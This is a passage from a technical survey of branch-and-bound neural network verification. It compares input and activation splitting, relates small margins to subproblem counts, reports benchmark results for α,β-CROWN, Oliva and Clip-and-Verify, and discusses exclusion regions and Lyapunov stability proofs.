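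- Input splitting with interval arithmetic can't settle a square on the diagonal until its width is below μ. If the search cuts every undecided square into four, it ends with 766 squares for μ = 0.01 and 98,302 for μ = 0.0001.
- Activation splitting needs two subproblems at any margin. A network can compute the larger of two numbers with one ReLU unit, which here is on when x₁ > x₂ and off when x₁ < x₂. In both cases the function is linear and at least μ.
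- A good linear relaxation needs no splitting at all. The larger of two numbers is at least their average, which is μ everywhere.

The example simplifies a construction from *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026). The original version has 100 inputs and combines up to 128 such pairs, with margins as small as 0.00001. The verifier PyRAT proved all 14 of these networks robust in an average of 21 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two. A tiny margin alone therefore does not make a property hard for every verifier.

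In larger networks, the limit on the number of patterns is far too high to matter. A network with 512 units has up to 2^512 patterns, a number with 155 digits, so any levelling off that a verifier reaches in practice must have another cause.

### How the bound rises along a path

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records how the lower bound changes during activation splitting, along paths that start from the original problem and fix one more unit at each step. In a successful proof, every path ends at a subproblem whose lower bound is above zero.

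They ran α,β-CROWN on robustness problems for five image classifiers with 512 to 6,756 ReLU units. The bound rose or stayed level in 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of steps, depending on the network. On four of the networks, the bound never fell along at least 97 per cent of paths. On the fifth, a handwritten-digit network with four layers of 256 units, it never fell along 72 per cent of paths. The bound can fall because α,β-CROWN sets the slopes of its lower lines again for each subproblem, and the new slopes may be worse.

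Ren and colleagues give path lengths for two problems, one with 104 paths and one with 1,959. No path needed more than 40 splits, and most needed at most seven (67 per cent in the first problem and 59 per cent in the second). The smallest network in the study has 512 units, so these paths ended long before every unit was fixed.

The bound rises regularly enough for a rough forecast, which the program BMINER uses to skip steps. Suppose the bound is −2 at the start and −1.2 after four splits. It has risen by 0.2 per split, so it should reach zero after ten. BMINER fixes ten units at once, checks the result and corrects its estimate. This reduced the average verification time by 17 to 29 per cent compared with α,β-CROWN, although some problems took up to 17 per cent longer.

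If the bound rose by the same amount at every split, the work would level off as the margin shrinks, much sooner than the number of patterns suggests. Suppose the first bound is 2 below the true minimum and every split raises it by 0.2. With a margin of 1, each path needs six splits to bring the bound above zero, which gives 64 final subproblems. With a margin of 0.1, each path needs ten splits, which gives 1,024. With a margin of 0.0001, every bound is another 0.0999 lower, but ten splits are still enough, so the number stays at 1,024.

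This calculation is a simple model, and the work levels off at a smaller margin if later splits gain less than earlier ones. But it can be used to distinguish the two kinds of branching. In a first-order cluster around a quadratic minimum, the number of boxes grows by the same factor each time the margin becomes 100 times smaller. Under activation splitting with steady gains, the growth stops once the margin is well below the gain from one split.

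### Changing the kind of branching

Bunel and colleagues compared input splitting and activation splitting using the same rebuilt relaxation for both. The two methods performed about equally well on the aircraft-avoidance networks, but activation splitting was slower on the collision-detection network.

Choosing the cuts well mattered more than the kind of cut. On 20 aircraft-avoidance properties, picking the most promising input cut instead of always halving the longest side reduced the number of subproblems about tenfold.

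If a cluster of input boxes were the main problem on these networks, activation splitting should have helped, since it creates no input boxes. It didn't, which is evidence against such a cluster. But the pieces that activation splitting creates could cluster in a similar way. Each on/off choice cuts the region along a kink, and many kinks can pass close to the minimizer. The pieces between them have small true minima, so their bounds may be the last to rise above zero. The published results include the numbers of subproblems and solved properties, but not where the subproblems lie.

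Bunel and colleagues took the similar slowdown of all their programs as a sign that hard properties are hard for any solver. However, most of these programs rely on the same triangle relaxation, and Reluplex uses a looser version of it. If that relaxation is poor for a certain property, they will all be slow on it. The similar trends show that the difficulty doesn't depend on the kind of branching, but a program with different bounds might not slow down in the same way.

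### Missed counterexamples

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, changed only the order in which a verifier visits its subproblems. Their program, Oliva, starts with those that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, scoring each by the number of splits so far and how far its bound is below zero.

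The order should matter only for false properties, because a proof has to settle every subproblem anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that Oliva took about as long as the same verifier with the usual order on true properties, but was typically two and a half to three times faster on false ones for two of the image networks. On one network with 3,172 units, Oliva solved 154 of 173 problems, compared with 42 for the usual order. Most of the additional problems are probably false properties, since changing the order does little for proofs.

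Ren and colleagues compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems, with 1,000 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN proved 364 properties, found seven counterexamples and left 129 problems unsolved. Oliva found 44 counterexamples, so at least 37 of those 129 problems, more than a quarter, were false properties.

Missed counterexamples thus account for a substantial share of timeouts on image classifiers, at least in this test, but they can't explain why true properties with small margins are slow to verify.

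### Networks with a known answer

Troxell and colleagues built 225 robustness problems, each with a 600-second time limit, to find out what makes verifiers fail. Nearly all of them come with a mathematical reason why the network is robust, so a timeout on one of those can't be due to a missed counterexample.

| Construction | Why the network is robust | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | An exact solver finds the distance to the decision boundary, and the region stops short of it | 19 of 31 |
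| Exclusive pairs | At least one unit in every pair is always on | 13 of 14 |
| Input corners | The margin function is concave, so its minimum is at a corner of the region | 19 of 22 |
| Paired constants | Two units differ only by a constant, so their difference is never negative | 36 of 46 |
| Constant on the region | The first layers turn every allowed input into the same point | 5 of 5 |
| Contracting layers | Each layer shrinks any change to the input | 50 of 50 |
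| Attention (two kinds) | The output can't change enough to alter the answer | 35 of 35 |
| Polynomial network | The region lies just to one side of the decision boundary | 16 of 22 |

The polynomial networks are an exception, because their robustness was inferred from a numerical search, not proved. The search started from 50 random points and did not find the decision boundary in the region.

The exact-radius problems come closest to isolating the effect of the margin. The region's radius ranges from 0.5 to at least 0.9999 times the distance to the boundary. Between 0.99 and 0.9999, the region becomes 1 per cent wider, while the gap between it and the boundary becomes 100 times smaller. These problems account for 12 of α,β-CROWN's 32 timeouts, the largest share. However, the published total combines these radii with networks of many sizes, so we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty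 comes from the gap.

### Five measures of difficulty

Troxell and colleagues describe each problem by five numbers, which they call its difficulty profile:

- **Minimum margin:** the lowest value of the margin function at a sample of points in the region.
- **Interval gap:** the difference between this sampled minimum and the interval-propagation bound, divided by the size of the sampled minimum.
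- **Unstable fraction:** the share of units that are unstable under interval propagation.
- **Local complexity:** the logarithm of the number of clearly different slopes at the sampled points, which estimates how many linear pieces matter.
- **Effective dimension:** the number of inputs over which the slope is spread. It is 1 if only one input affects the margin function and r if r inputs affect it equally.

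Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on these problems and on two competition benchmarks. On a benchmark of fully connected digit classifiers, the last 16 of 90 problems had interval gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. They consider loose bounds the main obstacle there.

On OVAL21, seven of the 30 problems had an effective dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value among the digit classifiers. No more than two of the five verifiers proved any one of these seven problems. The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small, so unstable units seem to be a problem mainly when many inputs affect the margin.

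The input-corner problems can be slow without many linear pieces. Their local complexity was zero, meaning that the sampled slopes were all alike, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew. Their effective dimension was also close to zero, which its formula allows only if the margin function is almost flat at the sampled points. The samples therefore showed no sign of an isolated minimizer.

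The interval gap is the measure most closely related to cluster theory. For first-order bounds, the error on a region of width W is about KW, so the gap is about KW/μ. A sign proof is certain to finish once its boxes are narrower than μ/K, which is roughly the region's width divided by the gap. With a gap of 200,000, the boxes may have to be 200,000 times narrower than the region.

So a large gap also isn't clear evidence of loose bounds, because making the margin 100 times smaller raises the gap about 100-fold even if the bounds stay the same. Troxell and colleagues rejected a separate measure that combined the margin with looseness because it was too sensitive when the margin was small, a weakness the interval gap shares.

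The sampled minimum is also unreliable when there are many inputs. Suppose a margin function is linear and depends equally on 3,072 inputs, the number in a small colour photograph. Its minimum is at one corner of the region. At a randomly chosen corner, the function typically differs from its central value by only about 2 per cent of the gap between the central value and the minimum. Even a sample three standard deviations below average covers only about 5 per cent of that gap. The sampled margin can therefore be large when the true margin is tiny, so this profile can't rule out a margin effect in image classifiers.

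### Moving a region towards a curved boundary

The polynomial networks allow a more direct test. Troxell and colleagues chose a point on the decision boundary and centred the region 0.02 away from it, leaving a small buffer between the region and the point. They then ran α,β-CROWN on five problems for each setting, allowing 300 seconds per problem.

| What changed | Setting | Timeouts (of 5) | Average time when solved |
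|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 50 | 0 | 9.1 s |
| | 300 | 0 | 8.4 s |
| Buffer | 0.005 | 0 | 7.9 s |
| | 0.001 | 1 | 6.6 s |
| | 0.0001 | 4 | 7.9 s |
| Degree of the polynomial | 10 | 0 | 7.9 s |
| | 22 | 3 | 8.9 s |

Adding inputs made no difference, but runs with a smaller buffer timed out. This is evidence that the margin is a cause of the slowdown and that the number of inputs alone is not. However, reducing the buffer from 0.005 to 0.0001 also makes the region a third wider, which may have contributed to the timeouts.

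The times don't look like the effect of a growing cluster. The solved problems took about eight seconds at every buffer setting, and the others didn't finish. If boxes were piling up gradually, one would expect some problems to take 50 or 100 seconds as the buffer shrinks. In a separate set of single runs, problems with buffers of 0.002, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0002 took between 32 and 35 seconds, while the one with a buffer of 0.0001 timed out after 360 seconds. These jumps could come from the program switching from one method to the next, but with so few runs this is only a guess.

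Loose bounds may also explain the effect of the degree. In the single runs with a buffer of 0.005, all four problems of odd degree (17, 19, 19 and 21) timed out, while all those of even degree, up to 22, finished. An even power curves upwards everywhere, but an odd power above 1 curves downwards for negative inputs and upwards for positive ones, which makes it harder to enclose between straight lines.

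### The experiment that would decide

No published study appears to record where a network verifier's final input boxes lie, or to fit the number of subproblems as a function of the margin. Both are possible with existing programs. *Closing the Loop* defines a subproblem as a piece of the input region together with a list of fixed units, so a log of the search could include the piece and the list for each subproblem. The input-splitting algorithm in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) already keeps a list of undecided boxes.

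A suitable experiment would use ReLU networks with two to ten inputs and proceed as follows:

1. Find the minimum of the margin function and all the points where it occurs, using an exact solver.
2. Keep the network and the region fixed, and add a constant to the output to set margins from 1 down to 0.000001 of the function's range.
3. Run input splitting with a fixed cutting rule, and record the position, width and lower bound of every final box.
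4. Repeat the runs with interval propagation and with linear relaxation, to see how the prefactor K changes the count.
5. Repeat them with activation splitting.

The positions of the boxes alone wouldn't show whether a cluster is causing the slowdown. For μ + (x − 1)² on [0, 2] with μ = 0.0001 and K = 1, the integral estimate gives 312 boxes. For μ + |x| on [−1, 1] with the same μ and K, it gives only 18. In both searches, half the boxes are within 0.01 of the minimizer, a region that makes up 1 per cent of the interval, yet only the quadratic one has a severe cluster.

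How the number of boxes grows as the margin μ shrinks is therefore as important as where the boxes are. If a cluster around an isolated minimizer is responsible, the search on a ReLU network should add roughly the same number of boxes each time μ halves. If the minimum lies along a face, the count should grow like a power of 1/μ, with the boxes concentrated along that face. If the bounds are loose everywhere, the boxes should be spread across the region and their number should soon stop growing. It would be strong evidence for a cluster of input boxes if the count levels off with activation splitting but keeps rising with input splitting.

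### Aircraft-avoidance networks

For networks with few inputs, a cluster plausibly explains part of the slowdown. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* found input splitting highly effective on small problems of this kind, so verifiers use it, and the box counts from global optimization apply directly when they do. Even with five inputs, a loose first-order bound can leave thousands of boxes around a sharp minimizer.

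The evidence suggests that a cluster isn't the main cause. Activation splitting performed about as well as input splitting with the same bounds, while better cuts and rebuilt relaxations made a large difference. For an isolated minimizer of a ReLU network, the theory also predicts that the number of boxes grows only logarithmically as the margin shrinks. A cluster would cause a severe slowdown only if the bounds were very loose compared with the slope, or if the minimum were flat or almost flat in some direction. Nobody has measured how often either occurs in these networks.

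### Image classifiers

For image classifiers, a cluster of input boxes doesn't cause the slowdown, because the leading verifiers don't cut the input region into boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls input splitting inefficient when there are many inputs and considers only activation splitting. Halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs once would produce 2^3072 boxes, a number with 925 digits.

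The evidence suggests that the slowdown has several other causes, which act together. Loose bounds leave the first subproblem far from a proof, unstable units require many splits when many inputs affect the margin, and some timeouts occur because the search missed a counterexample. A small margin makes the first two worse because the bound has to rise further along each path. Undecided pieces may still gather around the minimizer, but they would lie between kinks, so the formulas for box counts don't apply to them.

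## How can a cluster be removed or avoided?

The midpoint test works poorly near a smooth minimizer because the function's value barely changes there. The slope changes faster, reaching about λ₁d at distance d from the minimizer, where the value has risen by only about ½λ₁d². Several remedies from global optimization therefore use the slope, and some can delete a whole neighbourhood of the minimizer at once. Most of these remedies need second derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have at its kinks, so network verifiers mainly use other methods.

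### Testing the slope

A smooth minimizer inside the search region is a critical point, meaning that the slope there is zero. In one variable, the interval Newton test looks for critical points in an interval X with centre c by computing

N(X) = c − f′(c)/f″(X),

where f″(X) is an interval that contains every value of the second derivative on X. If f″(X) doesn't include zero, every critical point in X also lies in N(X). So if N(X) and X don't overlap, X has no critical point and the program can discard it. If N(X) lies inside X, there is exactly one. In all other cases, the program keeps only the overlap.

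Take x² − sin x, the second test function from 1993. Its slope is 2x − cos x and its second derivative is 2 + sin x. On [0, 1], the second derivative lies in [2, 2.842], and the slope at the centre is 0.1224. This gives

N(X) = 0.5 − 0.1224/[2, 2.842] ≈ [0.438, 0.457].

The result is inside [0, 1], so that interval contains exactly one critical point, which is a minimizer because the function curves upwards. Repeating the test on [0.438, 0.457] narrows the location to an interval less than 0.00002 wide. On [0.5, 1], the test gives about [0.440, 0.480]. These two intervals don't overlap, so the program discards [0.5, 1] without cutting it.

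In several variables, the Krawczyk test multiplies by an approximate inverse of the Hessian instead of dividing. If the box it computes lies inside the original box, the original box contains a solution, and a stricter version of the condition proves that there is only one. Schichl and Neumaier trace the basic theorem to William Kahan's lecture notes of 1968. Puranik and Sahinidis (2017), in *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization*, list such tests among the standard tools of interval-based solvers, but add that these solvers are often slower than those that don't guard against rounding errors.

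### Deleting a whole neighbourhood

An exclusion region is a neighbourhood of a known solution that provably contains no other solution. The one-variable case shows how to find its size. Let z be an approximate minimizer, x a true critical point at distance s from z, and M a bound on the size of the third derivative. Since the slope at x is zero, Taylor's theorem gives

0 = f′(z) + f″(z)(x − z) + ½f‴(ξ)(x − z)²

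for some ξ between z and x. Dividing by f″(z) and taking absolute values gives

s ≤ b + Bs², with b = |f′(z)/f″(z)| and B = M/(2|f″(z)|).

If b is small, this inequality fails for every s between about b and 1/B, so no critical point can lie at those distances.

For x² − sin x, take z = 0.45. The slope there is −0.000447, the second derivative is 2.435, and the third derivative is cos x, so M = 1. Then b = 0.000184 and B = 0.205, and the inequality fails from s = 0.0002 to s = 4.86. The program can therefore delete everything between −4.41 and 5.31 except [0.4498, 0.4502]. This one calculation covers all of [0.45, 5], the starting interval for a 1993 search in which first-order bounds left 4,671 boxes. The only other step is to compare the function's values at the two ends of that interval, because a minimizer at an endpoint need not be a critical point.

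Schichl and Neumaier prove the corresponding result for systems of equations in n variables. Their exclusion regions can be as large as possible. For example, the equations x₁² + x₂² = 25 and x₁x₂ = 12 have a solution at (3, 4), and the theorem excludes other solutions from the interior of [2, 4] × [3, 5], a box with the next solution, (4, 3), at one corner. For another pair of quadratic equations, their exclusion box extends 1 unit from the solution in each direction, while the best older test they compare reaches 0.105.

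These regions can shrink quickly as the number of variables grows. The table gives the radius (half the width) of the exclusion box for a family of polynomial systems. The condition number measures how close the matrix of first derivatives is to being singular.

| Variables | New radius | Radius from the older test | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.021 | 3,022 |
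| 8 | 0.005 | 0.00002 | 3.7 × 10⁹ |
| 16 | 0.0000017 | 0.00000000002 | 9.4 × 10²¹ |

With 16 variables, the new region is about 85,000 times wider than the old one but still only a few millionths across. The conditioning worsens as the dimension increases, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the two.

*Exclusion regions for optimization problems*, by Schichl, Markót and Neumaier, applies this to minimization by using the equations that set the gradient to zero, so it needs third derivatives of the function. It also covers minimizers on the boundary of the region. In one example, the minimizer is at the corner (−10, −10), where the function rises at rates of 175 and 176 along the two axes. These slopes can't fall to zero within 4.375 units of the corner, so no other critical point is that close.

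Their most realistic example fits three parameters to 15 data points. Back-boxing with an interval Newton test failed to isolate the solution, but the third-order method gave an exclusion box with a radius of 0.00012 and located the solution to within 0.00001. Further iterations improved this to about 10⁻¹¹. Each parameter could range from 0.01 to 1, so the search still had to clear nearly the whole region in the usual way.

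### Placing a box around a known minimizer

Back-boxing, which Ronald Van Iwaarden described in his 1996 thesis, begins by running a local optimizer. The program places a box around the point it finds, proves that the box contains no other minimizer, and removes the box from the search. The rest of the surrounding box can be cut into at most 2n new boxes. A related technique, ε-inflation, starts with a tiny box around an approximate solution and enlarges it to help an interval Newton test succeed.

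Kearfott (2014), in *Some Observations on Exclusion Regions in Branch and Bound Algorithms*, explains that an exclusion box around a minimizer leaves a cluster around it if it is too small and locates the minimizer poorly if it is too large. His program GlobSol makes the box's width proportional to the square root of the width at which the search stops, which matches the size of a first-order cluster around a smooth minimizer. In the 1993 example, the 2,048 boxes left at a width of about 0.000001 extended 0.00098 on each side of the minimizer, so one box of radius 0.001 would have replaced them all, but it would have located the minimizer only to within 0.001.

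GlobSol doesn't prove that such a box contains a minimizer. Its final list of boxes still covers every global minimizer, but some of the boxes may contain none. Kearfott accepts this because the equations for a constrained minimum are often singular or nearly so. When they are, an interval Newton test either fails or works only on boxes too small to prevent a cluster.

He also proposes using the constraints to prove that a thin layer just outside the box contains no feasible points. This could save a great deal of work, because in ten dimensions, covering one face of a box that is 32 small boxes wide takes about 35 trillion small boxes. On 26 test problems, the method cleared the layer next to at least one face in 14 cases but never next to every face. In the best case, it cleared the layer next to 32 of 44 faces.

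### Bounds that hold only where they are needed

Dym's quasi branch-and-bound uses bounds that need to be valid only on boxes that contain a global minimizer. If a box's bound is above the best value found so far, the program can safely discard the box.

The second-order version uses the bound from the sign proof, f(c) − ½Bρ², where B is an upper bound on the curvature and ρ is the distance from the centre c to a corner. An example is x₁² + x₂² on [−1, 1]², with the minimizer at the centre of a box of width w. A first-order method that uses only the function's steepest slope leaves about 2π/w boxes, or 628 at w = 0.01 and 62,832 at w = 0.0001. The second-order quasi bound with B = 2 leaves one box at either width.

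The number of surviving boxes still grows with the dimension. For the sum of squares, a box survives if its centre is at most ρ from the minimizer, where ρ is proportional to √n. This leaves 9 boxes in four dimensions, 201 in ten and 585,129 in twenty. If B is larger than the true curvature, more boxes survive.

Dym's third-order version also uses the fact that the Hessian at a minimizer can't have a negative eigenvalue. If the Hessian at the centre of a box has an eigenvalue too far below zero, the program discards the box. Otherwise it runs Newton's method from the centre and discards the box if the steps shrink more slowly than they would if the box contained a minimizer. The resulting bound is exact close to a minimizer with positive curvature in every direction.

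In tests on a bowl-shaped function of two variables with many ripples, the first-order method visited more and more boxes as the search went deeper and ran out of time after ten minutes. The second- and third-order methods visited most of their boxes early, while the boxes were still large. On ten similar three-variable problems, the second-order quasi method needed about 5,100 iterations on average, compared with 9,900 for an ordinary second-order method that computes slopes.

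When the minimum was on the edge of the region, the basic quasi method overestimated it by 0.00025 on average, because the method assumes a slope of zero at the minimizer. A modified version, which evaluates boxes on the edge at a point on that edge, found the correct minimum in about 1,300 iterations.

Dym also tested nine standard functions with a limit of one hour each. On the Goldstein–Price function, a combination of the two quasi methods took 82 seconds, while αBB took 2,659. But on the four functions with four or six variables, none of the methods reached the required accuracy in time.

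### Minimizers that defeat these methods

The interval Newton test fails if the second derivative can be zero. For x⁴, the second derivative is 12x², and its range over any interval around the minimizer at 0 includes zero, so dividing by that range puts no limit on where critical points can lie. Schichl and colleagues say that no known technique removes the cluster around such a minimizer. One heuristic limits the work by keeping a single larger box there.

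Minimizers that form a curve are even harder to handle. The function (x₂ − x₁²)² is zero along a parabola, so every neighbourhood of one minimizer contains others and no exclusion region exists. A function has no second derivative at a kink, but second-order information is less necessary at a sharp minimizer, because first-order bounds already keep the number of boxes from growing.

### Clipping boxes in network verification

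A linear relaxation can replace an exclusion region for a ReLU network, since it is exact on any box where every unit is stable. Bounds on the slopes can also help. If they show that the margin function only rises as one input increases, the verifier can fix that input at its lowest value, where the function reaches its minimum.

If some units are unstable, the relaxation still gives a linear function that lies below the margin function. Even when its minimum over the box is negative, this function may be positive on most of the box, and the part where it is positive needs no further work. *Clip-and-Verify* shrinks the box to discard some of that part. For example, if the box is [0, 1]² and the linear function is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, the property can fail only in the corner triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. The smallest box around the triangle is [0, 0.5]², so the verifier can discard three quarters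 of the square without splitting it.

The paper calls this relaxed clipping. Its second method, complete clipping, uses the triangle itself to tighten the bounds on individual units. A unit that computes x₁ + x₂ has the range [0, 1] on the small square but only [0, 0.5] on the triangle. With one constraint, finding the exact bound takes little more than sorting n numbers, so a graphics processor can handle many units and boxes at once.

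The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties that each version proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural control (lsnc) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft avoidance | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

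Complete clipping removed 96 per cent of the subproblems on the control benchmark but cut the running time by only 27 per cent, because each subproblem took longer. On nn4sys it made the verifier slower. With clipping, the verifier proved one more property on the aircraft avoidance benchmark. On each of the other benchmarks, every version proved the same number of properties.

Relaxed clipping is less useful when many inputs matter. If the minimum of the linear function is g below zero, clipping shortens the box along an axis only if the function changes by more than g over the full length of that side. For an image with 3,072 equally important inputs, g must be less than 1/3,072 of the function's total range on the box, so clipping works only when the bound is already very close to a proof.

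Clipping also works with activation splitting, because fixing a unit as on or off restricts the possible inputs. The gains on image classifiers were modest. With β-CROWN, clipping raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet.

### Ending the search early

Activation splitting ends with linear pieces, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can decide even cases where the margin is exactly zero. The number of pieces may still be far too large in practice.

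Another option is to prove only that the function is above −δ, for a small tolerance δ. This has the same effect on the search as raising the margin by δ, so input splitting can finish even when the true margin is zero. But for a classifier, this doesn't guarantee the label, because the margin function may still be slightly negative.

A δ-complete solver builds this tolerance into its answers. It either proves that a condition has no counterexample or reports that a version of the condition loosened by δ has one, so a reported counterexample may be false. dReal, a widely used solver of this type, handles functions such as sines and exponentials. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) contrasts it with Z3, which is exact but was limited to polynomials at the time.

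### When the margin is zero at a known point

A margin of zero is unavoidable in one important use of neural networks, proving that a controller brings a system, such as a drone, to rest at an equilibrium. The proof can use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change as the system moves, V̇, must be negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, where it is zero because nothing moves. Both V and −V̇ therefore have a margin of zero at the equilibrium, and bisection alone can't finish the proof.

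The trouble occurs near the equilibrium, whose location is known in advance, so a verifier can leave out a small ball around it. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this to avoid numbers too small for the computer to represent. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also leaves out a ball, because the Lyapunov function's rate of decrease near the equilibrium is too close to zero for reliable numerical work. It does so even though its solver branches on the on/off states of units and so has only finitely many cases to check. According to the paper, the result can guarantee practical stability, meaning that the system ends up near the equilibrium, but doesn't prove that the system converges to the equilibrium.

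A smaller ball gives a stronger guarantee but requires more boxes. If −V̇ grows like the square of the distance from the ball's center, its minimum outside a ball of radius ρ is proportional to ρ². By the integral estimate for sign proofs, the number of boxes needed with first-order bounds grows like ρ⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, so halving the radius in a system with six variables multiplies the number by 64. With second-order bounds, each halving adds about as many boxes as the previous one.

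Linearization can close the gap by proving the inner part separately. Near the equilibrium at x = 0, the system moves at a rate Ax + g(x), where A is a matrix and g contains the terms that vanish faster than x. If the linear part is stable, there is a matrix P such that V = xᵀPx satisfies

V̇ = −‖x‖² + 2xᵀPg(x).

The proof is complete near the equilibrium if the last term is always smaller than ‖x‖². But both sides are zero at x = 0, and *LyZNet* (2024) warns that dReal will return a counterexample near that point. It is better to check 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ < 1, where Dg is the Jacobian of g. This condition implies the original one, and its left side is zero at the equilibrium, so the margin is largest there.

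*Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) gives an example of P with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). It suits the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system in which x₁ changes at the rate −x₂ and x₂ at the rate x₁ − x₂ + x₁²x₂. Only the last term is nonlinear, so g = (0, x₁²x₂). Here 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ is at most 2.59‖x‖², which is below 0.94 within 0.6 of the equilibrium, so V decreases everywhere in that ball except at the equilibrium. A solver can check the region outside the ball, where −V̇ starts at about 0.26. If the excluded ball had a radius of only 0.001, −V̇ would start at about 0.000001.

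Recent work uses the same division. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves a strict decrease near the equilibrium before it verifies the area around its training points. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses a more general bound for the inner part, based on the system's lowest-order terms, and checks the outer part with dReal and α,β-CROWN. Its bound can also apply where linearization fails because the linear part is zero, as in ẋ = −x³. Linearization also fails if a ReLU controller gives the system a kink at the equilibrium.

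Verification can be very slow even away from the equilibrium. *Clip-and-Verify* includes Lyapunov proofs for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with a limit of three days each. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within the limit. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. For a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.
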